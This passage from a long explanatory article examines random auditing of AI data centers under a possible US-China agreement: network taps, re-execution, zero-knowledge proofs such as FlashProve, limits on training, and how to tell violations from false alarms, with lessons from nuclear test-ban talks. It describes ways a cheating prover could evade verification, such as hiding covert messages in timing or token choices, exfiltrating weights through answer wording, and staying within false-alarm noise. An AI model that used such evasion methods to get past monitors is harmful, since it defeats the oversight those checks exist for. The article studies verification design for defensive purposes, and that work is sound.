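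States would probably also judge the risk differently from mayors and taxpayers. Mayors changed their behavior after an audit that left their future risk the same, and taxpayers responded to a letter. A government could calculate the detection probability from the terms of the agreement, as Cankaya does in his draft, and would have less reason to change its behavior after one inspection. It could also put far more effort into finding what the inspectors do not check. Village officials in Java had only a few months between hearing about the audit and finishing the road, and some apparently still found jobs for their relatives.

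## How would random auditing work in AI data centers?

Random inspection of AI data centers is still mostly at the stage of proposals and prototypes. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to hold government talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes these talks as among the most important results of the May summit in Beijing, but vulnerable to worries about access and verification because of rivalry over hardware, markets and military uses. In November, the Safe AI Forum paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) described approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing, and discussion with public authorities and industry.

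Cankaya's design for random auditing between hostile states is probably the most detailed. It relies mainly on infrastructure, though cryptographic proofs could replace part of it.

### Recording everything and opening a little

In Shavit's 2023 scheme, inspectors examine a random sample of the chips. Cankaya would instead record the traffic going in and out of them. This would work with chips already installed, and neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. He doubts that rival states could ever agree on a chip they both trust, since researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

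Suppose someone sends a question to an AI model in a monitored data center. The model runs on a "pod" of a few hundred chips, which can communicate with the outside world only through a monitored cable. A *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, records the question, the answer, and everything else that passes. The tap is too simple to interpret the traffic, and only computes a *hash* of each small batch. A hash is a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered the batch, so it serves as a commitment to the record.

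The verifier receives only the hashes. The prover keeps the full records, or a way to reproduce them exactly, and lists what each stretch of traffic was.

The prover has good reason to worry about a rival's device on its cables. In Cankaya's design, a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends out. The prover can compute the same hashes from its own records and compare them with this copy to confirm that nothing else has left the building. A malicious tap might still hide a message in the timing of its signals. To prevent this, the prover's equipment receives each signal and resends it at a different time, and a second splitter lets the verifier check that the hashes arrived unchanged. The splitters are only fused glass fibers, so both sides can inspect them.

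Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends them through a one-way link to a small group of isolated computers inside the data center. The prover must then hand over the matching records, which it committed to before it knew the choice. The group contains at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks the records against the hashes, reassembles the question and answer, and runs the model again to see whether it gives the same answer. Software then looks for signs of a forbidden use. The result leaves the room only if all the sets agree, and if they find nothing wrong, it may contain only the hashes the verifier asked about.

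Running a large model takes fast, complicated chips, which are hard to secure. Cankaya addresses this by giving the chips the question but not the recorded answer. A simpler device that the verifier trusts then compares their answer with the recorded one. Even if someone has tampered with the chips, they can't fake a match, because they have no information about the recorded answer.

Under Cankaya's proposal, the prover fails an audit if a record is missing or doesn't match its hash. If rerunning the computation gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about it or there may have been a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. They must also investigate if the sets of computers give different results. A verifier could cause faults on purpose to get secret information out of the room, since each fault can carry one bit. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree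 in advance on how many faults are acceptable.

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent on a smaller scale. In a system called CIVET, simple computers analyze radiation measurements from a warhead and show inspectors only whether it passed, so the inspectors learn nothing about how it was built. An AI audit would need far more complicated software, and Cankaya's system is still at the design stage. He wants a system that a country could install within weeks or months, which may be optimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of methods for checking the use of AI chips, cites a warning that high standards of physical security could take several years to achieve in a related design.

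Keeping the records also lets the verifier examine them again with better software. A prover that finds a forbidden use today's software can't recognize still has to worry that software might detect it five years from now. But late discovery deters the prover only if exposure would still hurt by then. It would do little to deter a government that needed to keep its secret for only a month.

### Why the second run has to match the first

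Running the same model twice on the same question often gives slightly different results, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right and get 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips divide long sums among many small processors, and the order in which they combine the pieces can depend on how many other requests the chip is handling. This usually has no visible effect, but when two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

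These differences would let a cheating prover blame any mismatch on rounding. Even if only one honest computation in 1,000 failed to match, 11,000 checks a day would produce about 11 mismatches on a day when nobody cheated. If the verifier has to accept several versions of an answer, a prover can also use the choice between them to send hidden information past the tap.

Cankaya argues that the verifier can predict the differences if the prover records the type of chip, the exact model, the software, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these, a single number, changes from moment to moment. In a companion paper, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), he argues that the prover can keep these records without slowing down its service. He has written a program that imitates the rounding of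 an AI chip, so the verifier doesn't need the same type of chip. The program is a proof of concept, demonstrated on a fairly small model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and he has not yet tried to make it fast.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues accept that results will vary. Their method, Token-DiFR, compares an answer with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Harmless rounding should rarely produce a token to which the trusted copy assigns a low probability, while a different model would produce such tokens much more often. The prover doesn't have to reproduce every rounding error, but because the test is statistical, individual answers could still be disputed and some could contain hidden messages.

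### Why training is harder to re-run

Checking a finished model's answers is easier than checking how it was trained. A pod of a few hundred chips can answer questions by itself, so the tap only has to handle the modest traffic of questions and answers. A large training run may use a whole data center, whose chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. According to Cankaya, the verifier would have to draw its perimeter around the entire cluster or tap the much faster networks inside it. On those networks, the verifier would probably have to choose at random even which traffic to record.

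The usual proposal for training is to save the state of the model at intervals. A verifier can then pick an interval, start from the saved state, and check whether training on the recorded data produces the next saved state. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, the saved states divide it into 1,000 segments, and the prover broke the rules in 100 of them. The verifier would have to re-run 29 randomly chosen segments for a 95 percent chance of catching a violation. That is only 2.9 percent of the work, but it would take almost nine months on computers with 1 percent of the original cluster's capacity. In the 90 days of the run itself, those computers could re-run ten segments, which gives a 65 percent chance. Each saved state of a very large model might also take up 10 to 20 terabytes, so keeping them all would require 10 to 20 petabytes.

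Auditing a training run is slow because each unit is a large computation, even when the run is divided into 1,000 segments. When a data center answers billions of questions, each answer is a small unit, and the verifier can easily check thousands of them. Shorter training segments would help, but the prover would have to save the state more often.

Whether a prover can make training exactly repeatable without slowing it too much is also disputed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly trained models with repeatable software and very little slowdown, while the American company Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at about 5 percent. Skeptics point out that these results may not hold for the largest developers, whose software is different and changes quickly. A 5 percent slowdown would be within the 10 percent limit that Cankaya thinks governments and companies might accept for the whole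 verification system, but well above the 1 percent he would prefer.

### What a small re-execution budget can catch

Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, also relies on network taps and re-execution. If the verifier's computers had 1 percent of the data center's capacity, and re-running a computation took ten times as much work as the original run because they had to imitate the prover's chips, they could re-run 0.1 percent of all computations.

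With a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, a cheater can expect to get away with about 1,000 forbidden computations before the verifier picks one. This is an average, and a cheater could easily be luckier. The chance that the verifier has picked at least one of the first 1,000 is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

If one in 1,000 items is a violation, the verifier has a 50 percent chance of finding a violation within 693 random checks and a 95 percent chance within about 3,000.

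The earlier audit, with 11,000 checks a day, had only a 0.6 percent chance of catching a prover that made 10,000 forbidden requests in a day. If the verifier could re-run 0.1 percent of the same fleet's 17 billion daily requests, it would make 17 million checks a day and would almost certainly catch that prover. A prover that needed only 100 forbidden requests would still escape about 90 percent of the time.

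These figures again assume perfectly reliable checks. If the prover has used an approved model for a banned purpose, the answers will match, so detection depends entirely on the screening software. With 17 million checks a day, even a low rate of false alarms would be a serious problem.

### Replacing the closed room with a proof

The closed room is the most delicate part of Cankaya's design, because it brings the prover's secrets together with computers the verifier controls. A *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else, could make the room unnecessary. The prover could prove that a particular answer came from an approved model, and the verifier could check the proof on its own computers without seeing the model or, if the statement is worded suitably, the answer. The verifier would still need the taps, because it has to draw its sample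 from records the prover has already committed to.

Such proofs take far more work than the computations they verify. Cankaya bases his estimates on a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one GPU (the usual kind of AI chip) to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's computation on 2,048 tokens. At that speed, a GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day. His table shows what different numbers of GPUs could achieve in a fleet of 200,000.

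| GPUs making proofs | Share of the fleet | Proofs per day | Requests checked | A clean day rules out a violating share above (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 110 | 1 in 160 million | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,100 | 1 in 16 million | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 11,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 108,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.0028% |

Cankaya concludes that slow zero-knowledge proofs may already be fast enough for random auditing. People usually dismiss them as impractical because they imagine proving every answer. If the prover only has to prove answers that the verifier has already picked, the computing power needed depends on the number of checks, and 100 GPUs out of 200,000 is very little. But, as before, a limit of 0.028 percent leaves room for nearly 5 million forbidden requests a day.

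Cankaya also considers a model 100 times larger. In the tests of zkLLM, the computation needed for a proof grew roughly with the square root of model size, so each proof would take ten times as much computation, and 11,000 proofs a day would take 1,000 GPUs instead of 100. The same fleet could answer only about 170 million requests a day with such a model, so a limit of 0.028 percent would allow about 48,000 forbidden requests a day. The estimate depends on the square-root pattern holding for models far larger than those tested. If computation grew in proportion to model size instead, 11,000 proofs a day would take about 10,000 GPUs, or 5 percent of the fleet.

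Proving the whole computation may not always be necessary. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) apply random sampling within a single answer. The prover commits to the intermediate steps, then reveals only some of them, along randomly chosen paths. They tested this on a language model with 7 billion parameters and found it much faster than a full proof. The guarantee is weaker because a small sample of steps is less likely to catch an error that affects only a few of them.

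### How much does FlashProve change?

In November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a much faster system for proving which model wrote an answer. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, this kind of proof looks feasible with current methods and has commercial uses. For example, an outside evaluator could confirm that customers are getting the model it tested.

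Anthropic built the system, called FlashProve, with researchers at the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. On one GPU, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much as the normal software under its heaviest load. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would take about nine seconds at its measured speed.

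At FlashProve's 110 tokens a second, one GPU could prove about 9,300 requests of 1,024 tokens in a day. The 11,000 daily checks that would take 100 GPUs with zkLLM would take two with FlashProve. If the prover used all 100 GPUs, it could make about 930,000 proofs a day. A day of checks that found no violations would then rule out more than about 55,000 forbidden requests, compared with nearly 5 million with zkLLM.

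The verifier does little of the remaining work. A processor can check one proof in about 21 seconds on one thread, so a machine that checked 24 proofs at a time could check 11,000 in under three hours if the checks did not slow one another down. The prover has to spend about 39 minutes preparing the model before making any proofs, and must repeat this after roughly 16 million requests, or about once every four years at 11,000 proofs a day.

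The cost of a proof determines how many units the prover can afford to have checked. If it sets aside a share b of its computing for checks, and each check takes c times as much work as the original computation, the sampling rate is

s = b/c

The next table assumes that the prover sets aside 1 percent. The last row is for ZKML, an early system that Cankaya also describes. ZKML took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove a calculation with 189 million operations. The same cores could run the calculation in a few milliseconds at most, so the proof took about a million times as long, or longer.

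| Method | Work compared with the original | Units checked | Violations needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution that imitates the prover's chips | 10 times | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| FlashProve | about 80 times | 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 |
| zkLLM, in Cankaya's fleet | about 800 times | 1 in 80,000 | 240,000 |
| ZKML | about 1 million times | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

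The table's figures for FlashProve and ZKML measure different things, so they don't show that FlashProve is about 12,000 times better. The ZKML figure comes from a tiny model on ordinary processors, where the fixed work of making a proof is large relative to the work of running the model. The FlashProve figure comes from a very large model on GPUs and, as Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, uses reading a prompt as its baseline. A model reads all the tokens of a prompt together but writes its answer one token at a time, which usually takes more GPU time per token. FlashProve's overhead may therefore be lower than 72 times when compared with the total GPU time for answering questions.

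The comparison also leaves out several restrictions that would matter a lot in an audit. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, while real conversations and documents are often far longer. It works only with "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. According to Infobae, Anthropic also warns that how long a proof takes to make might reveal something about the model's parameters, which would be very interesting to a rival state.

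The most serious restriction is that the proof covers only a simplified version of the model. FlashProve works with whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token, while commercial services normally use numbers with fractions and often choose at random among likely tokens. Ticong reports that, of 192 answers the model wrote in the usual way, none matched the simplified version's first choice at every token. An honest company that ran its service normally would therefore fail a strict check. It could switch to the simplified version for all its customers, or the verifier could accept answers that are close, which would weaken the proof's guarantee.

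*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to solve this problem with a system meant to prove answers from a model running normally, with ordinary rounding and random choices. In Song's own tests on five models, the system did not wrongly reject any of about 3.8 million pieces of honest computation. The tests measured only false rejections. Song's claim that a cheater would fail rests on a mathematical argument, much of it checked by computer. If other researchers confirm the result, it would remove the biggest obstacle to using such proofs in an audit.

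Even a perfect proof of this kind would expose only the use of a banned model, not a banned use of an approved one. The prover could add a second proof that a screening model had been run on the answer and had not flagged it, but the verifier would still have to rely on the screening model's accuracy.

### Turning one training run into a million violations

Sparse sampling works only when the forbidden aim requires many violations, and a secret training run might look like a single one. Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose rules to prevent this. The prover must divide everything its computers do into separate computations. Each must start from an approved model and approved software, with limits on how much data goes in, how much comes out, and how much computing happens in between. Answering a question fits easily within these limits, because even a million tokens of text take up only about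 2 megabytes and the answer depends only on the text and the model.

Training doesn't fit within the limits. Suppose the limit is a million tokens per computation, and a prover wants to train a model on a trillion. The finished model depends on all trillion tokens, so the run as a single computation would be a million times too large. The prover could try to divide it into a million pieces, but each piece would need the state of the model at the end of the previous one, which is the same 10 to 20 terabytes as before. That is at least 5 million times the 2 megabytes of text.

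The prover can then either record the pieces truthfully, which openly breaks the limit, or record them as ordinary questions and answers, which makes each of the million records false. If the verifier ran the approved model on one of the recorded questions, it would get a different answer from the one recorded. Leaving the model's state in the chips' memory between pieces doesn't help the prover, because the verifier starts each re-run from only the approved model and the recorded input.

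Once the run consists of a million violations, even quite a sparse sample is likely to include one:

| Units checked | Expected number of false records in the sample | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 8,000 | 125 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1.6 million | 0.6 | 46% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

This is like making a thief empty hundreds of small containers instead of one large one. The last two rows show that the sampling rate still matters under these limits. With proofs as slow as ZKML's, a prover that set aside 1 percent of its computing for checks would still have a 99 percent chance of hiding the whole run.

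Physical limits could support the rules. Plan A would remove the fast network that connects racks of chips during training. If each rack could then send only 10 megabytes a second, sending a single update to a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours, assuming one byte per parameter. Training methods that need less communication would be slowed less, and nobody yet knows how much a determined developer could reduce the delay.

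Cankaya suggests checking the memory as well. The verifier fills a pod's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen parts of it. If the pod returns them correctly and quickly enough, the random data must have overwritten whatever the prover had stored there. He estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory but hours for its drives, and the pod can't serve customers in the meantime. The prover would therefore want few of these checks, but the verifier would want them often enough that little training could happen in between.

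It isn't yet clear whether limits like these can be tight enough to rule out training while still allowing everything customers want. A limit that suits text may be far too low for video. Reinforcement learning, a common way of improving models, is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because most of the work is the model answering questions, and only the updates that follow look like training. The limits also don't prevent small forbidden uses, such as asking an approved model for help with a weapon.

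## How can a violation be told from an error?

Most of the calculations so far assume that only a violation can raise a flag. In comments on the online copy of Cankaya's draft, two readers objected that one hit exposes a cheater only if a hit means cheating. Cankaya wants AI "inspector agents" to look for forbidden uses, and the readers argued that this will probably produce many false alarms. A cheater then doesn't have to avoid the sample, because it can keep its violations within the usual number of errors and wait for the verifier to get used to dismissing flags.

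A mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was an evasion attempt, a hardware fault or a screening software error. A cheater has little to fear if the verifier excuses every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate breach. Cankaya describes much of this problem, and mentions the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

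As a remedy, he proposes that engineers first test the system to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The two governments would also agree on a series of steps for disclosure and investigation, each revealing more than the last, until the process "robustly terminates in attribution to either technical error, or malice". The first step might be a request for an explanation, and the next a higher sampling rate for the suspicious part of the data center. Near the end, the prover's own staff and finally foreign inspectors might read the records.

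Cankaya leaves the steps out of his draft because he considers them partly political. One reader replied that the false-alarm rate is not political, because the detector produces it and it limits what any investigation can conclude, whoever runs it. This seems right, and we can calculate how much the rate matters.

### Ten flags a day

Suppose the verifier makes 1 million checks a day, and one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm. An honest prover then produces ten flags a day on average, but some days bring more. If the false alarms are independent of one another, the chance of exactly x flags in a day is

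P(x) = e^(−10) × 10^x / x!

To keep the chance of a wrong accusation below 1 percent per day, a verifier has to wait for 19 flags in a day before accusing the prover. An honest prover reaches 19 on about 0.7 percent of days. A cheater whose violations add three flags a day reaches it on only about 7 percent of days.

Three flags can represent a lot of cheating. Cankaya's fleet answers 17 billion requests a day, so a million daily checks cover one request in 17,000, and three flags correspond to about 51,000 forbidden requests. Without false alarms, the verifier would have a 95 percent chance of catching a cheater at this scale on the first day.

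Under this rule, the verifier also has a 0.7 percent chance each day of falsely accusing an honest government, which adds up to a 93 percent chance of at least one false accusation over a year.

### How evidence builds up

The verifier can tell a violation from an error more reliably if it adds up the flags over a longer period. The number of extra flags caused by cheating grows in proportion to time, while the random variation in false alarms grows only with the square root of time. In the next table, the chance of a wrong accusation is kept below 1 percent for each period.

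| Period | Average flags, honest prover | Flags needed for an accusation | Chance that the cheater reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 19 | 7% |
| 1 week | 70 | 91 | 51% |
| 2 weeks | 140 | 169 | 84% |
| 30 days | 300 | 342 | 99% |

Slow cheating is much harder to catch. The verifier needs about three weeks for a 95 percent chance of catching a cheater that adds three flags a day, but more than five months for one that adds a single flag a day. In that time, the slower cheater would make almost three times as many forbidden requests as the faster one would in three weeks.

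Even a large project can hide among false alarms if the sampling is sparse. The secret training run from the previous section, disguised as a million false records, would add about 59 flags at this sampling rate. It would have practically no chance of escaping detection if there were no false alarms, but about a two-in-three chance if it were spread evenly over 90 days with some 900 false alarms.

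A monthly test still gives an honest prover an 11 percent chance of at least one wrong accusation in a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) avoids this problem with a running score. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets, at fair odds, that the prover is cheating. If the prover is honest, the gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching $100, however long the betting goes on. A verifier that accuses only when the score reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever accusing an honest prover.

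In the example of ten flags a day, a suitable score is multiplied by 1.3 for every flag and divided by about 20 once a day. A day with ten flags therefore multiplies the score by 0.69, one with 13 by 1.5, and one with 19 by 7.3. If the cheater adds three flags a day, the score would reach 100 in just under two weeks on average.

Ortega-Fernandez and her colleagues tested their running score on AI servers that leak secret data through small changes in the wording of their answers. Depending on the model, between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one token that did not match when the verifier ran the model again. When an existing method was used to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it flagged nearly every honest server within 250 answers. The running score flagged none of them, and it typically detected the simpler form of the attack within 6 to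 14 answers. Attackers who knew more about the system and kept their changes small often went undetected for all 250 answers.

### Is cheating the likeliest explanation?

A verifier that thinks cheating unlikely needs stronger evidence than one that already suspects it. Bayes' rule says how much stronger:

odds of cheating after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the prover cheats / chance if it is honest)

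A day with 19 or more flags is about ten times as likely with the cheater as with an honest prover. If the verifier initially put the chance of cheating at 1 percent, such a day should raise its estimate to 9 percent. A running score of 100 would raise the estimate to about 50 percent, and the verifier would need a score of about 1,900 to be 95 percent sure. The cheater would reach 1,900 about a week after reaching 100. A verifier that began ten times as skeptical would need only about six more days to be equally sure.

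A verifier therefore loses fairly little by being skeptical, as long as the false-alarm rate stays at ten a day. But a software update might raise that rate to 13, the same total that cheating would produce. Suppose the verifier considers a faulty update 20 times as likely as cheating. Because both would produce the same number of flags, counting for longer won't change that ratio. Counting can reveal that the number of flags has changed, but to find the cause, the verifier has to investigate individual flags, and even if the prover is cheating, ten of every 13 will be false alarms.

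Some of those investigations may never reach a conclusion. Engineers can reproduce a software bug, but a cosmic ray that flipped one bit six weeks ago leaves nothing to examine. Cankaya's ladder would have to allow for flags that nobody can explain, and the number of them would itself be evidence.

### The price of requiring several findings

A cautious verifier might refuse to accuse anyone on the basis of one flag, even when false alarms are very rare. Without false alarms, a 95 percent chance of at least one detection requires an average of three detections, as before, but a 95 percent chance of at least five requires an average of about 9.2. A verifier that waits for five flags therefore lets a party cheat about three times as much before facing the same risk of accusation.

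| Findings required | Average detections needed for a 95% chance | Violations needed if the verifier checks 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 9,200 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 15,700 |

Requiring five findings instead of one barely reduces the chance of catching a cheater whose aim takes a million violations, because the verifier would expect about 1,000 detections. If the aim takes only 5,000 violations, the chance falls from 99 percent to 56 percent.

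### Exact rules and rules of judgment

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on what the rule forbids. Whether an approved model produced an output is a question with a definite answer, and Cankaya calls checks against an approved list unambiguous. Deciding whether the output was part of a covert influence campaign requires judgment by a person or an AI inspector.

Even the first question has a definite answer only if re-execution gives exactly the same result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) mentions a test in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although it always chose the token with the highest computed probability. When the provider and the verifier use the same random numbers to choose tokens, over 98 percent of tokens match. The verifier can then measure how much honest results vary on trusted hardware and flag only larger differences.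 But the range of honest results widens as the verifier allows more kinds of hardware. For one model in the paper, differences between two types of chip made a small change in the settings hard to detect.

Rules that require judgment are likely to produce far more errors. Suppose the verifier screens 17 million requests a day, as the re-execution budget in the previous section would allow. If the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will raise 1,700 false alarms a day. If one request in a million is forbidden, there will also be 17 genuine flags, or about 1% of the total. Someone would have to read every flagged request, including customers' private conversations. Even when a flag is correct, the verifier could wrongly blame the government, because a private customer may have broken the rule without the government's knowledge.

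AI inspectors can also miss violations that a simple program would catch. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) reports a test in which two AI verifiers assessed files of evidence about work on computer networks, some with planted defects such as outdated data. The verifiers accepted all 24 defective files, while a rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound ones. The comparison favors the checker because the researchers wrote it for exactly those defects, but the result is still a good reason to use fixed rules wherever people can specify a defect in advance.

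Governments could sometimes turn a question of judgment into an exact one. For example, they could require every answer to pass an agreed screening program instead of banning influence campaigns in general terms. An auditor would only have to rerun the program, not decide what counts as a campaign. However, the prover would also have the program and could test different wordings until one passed. The narrower rule would cause fewer false alarms but let more misuse through.

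### Second checks and independent equipment

Checking each flag a second time can make violations much easier to tell from errors. Suppose a second test always confirms a real violation but confirms only one false alarm in 100. The ten false alarms a day would then fall to one every ten days. Two confirmed flags in a day would be enough for an accusation, with less than a 1 percent chance of a false accusation each day. The cheater that adds three flags a day would reach this limit on 82 percent of days, compared with 7 percent under the earlier limit.

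This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, studied an AI system whose honest answers vary from run to run. The verifier repeated each computation and accepted the claimed answer if it was similar enough to the new ones. Even with five repetitions, it accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers. The limit for "similar enough" was too generous, and more repetitions could not correct that. With a limit set separately for each computation, the verifier caught 19 of the 29. With the best fixed limit that also accepted every honest answer, it caught nine. The study is small, but the reasoning applies to any badly chosen limit.

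In one of Alimoğlu's early runs, two honest answers to the same question looked completely different because the software had picked up settings from the computer it ran on. Running both tests on different equipment would probably expose such a fault, which is one advantage of Cankaya's three sets of computers from separate suppliers.

But Cankaya's design releases a result only if all the sets agree, so a cheater could also rig the set it supplies to disagree whenever the others find a violation. The audit would then report a fault instead. The disagreement would still trigger an investigation, so this excuse would become less believable if the cheater used it often. Letting two of the three sets decide would stop one set from blocking a result, but both governments would then have to trust the third party's equipment.

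### Measuring the error rate

All of these calculations depend on knowing how often honest work raises a flag. A trial that produces only ten false alarms leaves that rate uncertain by about a third, or about three flags a day, which is as many as the cheater adds. Reducing the uncertainty to about 10 percent would take roughly 100 false alarms. At one per 100,000 checks, that means 10 million checks, or ten days of the verifier's entire capacity, and the verifier may have to start again after a change of chips or software.

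The verifier also has to know that the prover was honest during the trial. If the prover cheats then, the verifier counts the violations as normal errors, and the prover can keep cheating at the same rate afterwards without exceeding the expected error rate. The verifier should therefore measure the error rate on computations it has run itself or can fully inspect.

A detector's measured error rate may not hold once someone is trying to fool it. Researchers have built classifiers that infer what an AI chip is doing from signs such as how busy it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that this work did not involve adversaries, so it is unclear whether the classifiers would work under a treaty. The party being inspected could also deliberately make honest work look suspicious, so that the verifier has to raise its threshold for flagging a violation.

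### Three inspections or seven?

Negotiators faced a similar problem in the talks on a nuclear test ban. In the late 1950s, scientists from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, estimated how many earthquakes would look the same on a seismograph as an underground explosion of about five kilotons. They put the number at between 20 and 100 a year in continental areas, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* The seismic signal served as a flag, and inspectors would then have to visit the site for a second, more reliable check.

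The Soviet Union saw these inspections as a cover for espionage. "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom," Nikita Khrushchev said, according to TIME's *Russia*. The United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and was asking for seven by February 1963. Moscow said it might agree to two or three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

Suppose 50 suspicious events occurred in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors visited some of the 50 at random. Three visits would have a 28 percent chance of including a test, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. A seismologist could help estimate these chances but could not say which was high enough. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a publication on military and foreign policy, both three and seven were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a technical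 expert.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, wanted more assurance without exposing more secrets. His *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* pointed out that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two for the Kuriles alone, which he thought would deter secret tests about as well as a general quota of five. If the quotas covered five years instead of one, with a ceiling for each year, the United States could make up to seven inspections in a year that seemed especially suspicious.

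Wiesner's idea would apply quite well to AI. Each step up Cankaya's ladder exposes more of the prover's secrets, so the prover will probably insist on limiting how often the verifier can take one. The two sides could agree on a larger quota for data centers that serve ordinary customers, where judgments about misuse would cause most of the false alarms, and a smaller one for military sites. The smaller quota would be enough only if the military sites produced few false alarms, just as most of the Soviet Union had few earthquakes.

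Better detection did not settle the 1963 dispute over inspections for a nuclear test ban. That March, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that advances in seismology had made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted, but the United States still wanted seven inspections. Panda (2026) writes in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and that the parties to an arms-control treaty decide for themselves whether what they observe is consistent with the rules. The treaty signed later in 1963 did not ban underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspections. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

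## What happens after inspectors find a violation?

In January 1961, while diplomats were still arguing over how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what anyone would do after detecting one. In his *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?", Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that even a very high chance of detection won't deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He had compared the possible reactions, from the disapproval of world opinion to rearmament, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the research organization RAND.

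As with Olken's road audits in Java, what matters for deterrence is the chance of a finding that leads to a penalty. If the injured side acts on a detected violation with probability w, and otherwise does nothing, so that the cheater keeps its gain, the earlier threshold becomes

qw ≥ G/(G + L)

If the authorities act on only one discovery in five, the chance of detection needed to deter the warehouse owner rises from 10 percent to 50 percent. If they act on fewer than one in ten, no amount of inspection will deter the owner.

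*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out several reasons Iklé expected a weak response. The public may doubt the evidence, and a democratic government needs public support to impose penalties, so the evidence has to seem authoritative and impartial. The injured government may also have long-term policies that seem more promising than punishing a past violation. Iklé expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short". He also thought that economic and political sanctions would be hard to sustain and would most affect cautious violators, who are the easiest to deter anyway.

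That left military measures, which Iklé divided into two kinds. "Restorative" measures return both sides to where they would have been without the agreement. If one side secretly tests weapons, for example, the other resumes testing. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, a purely restorative response sets L to zero, so cheating is worthwhile unless both detection and the response are certain. "Punitive" measures leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied, for instance by starting an arms race that the cheater will lose. They should deter better, but the injured side must pay for the weapons and accept the dangers of the race, which Iklé called a double sacrifice.

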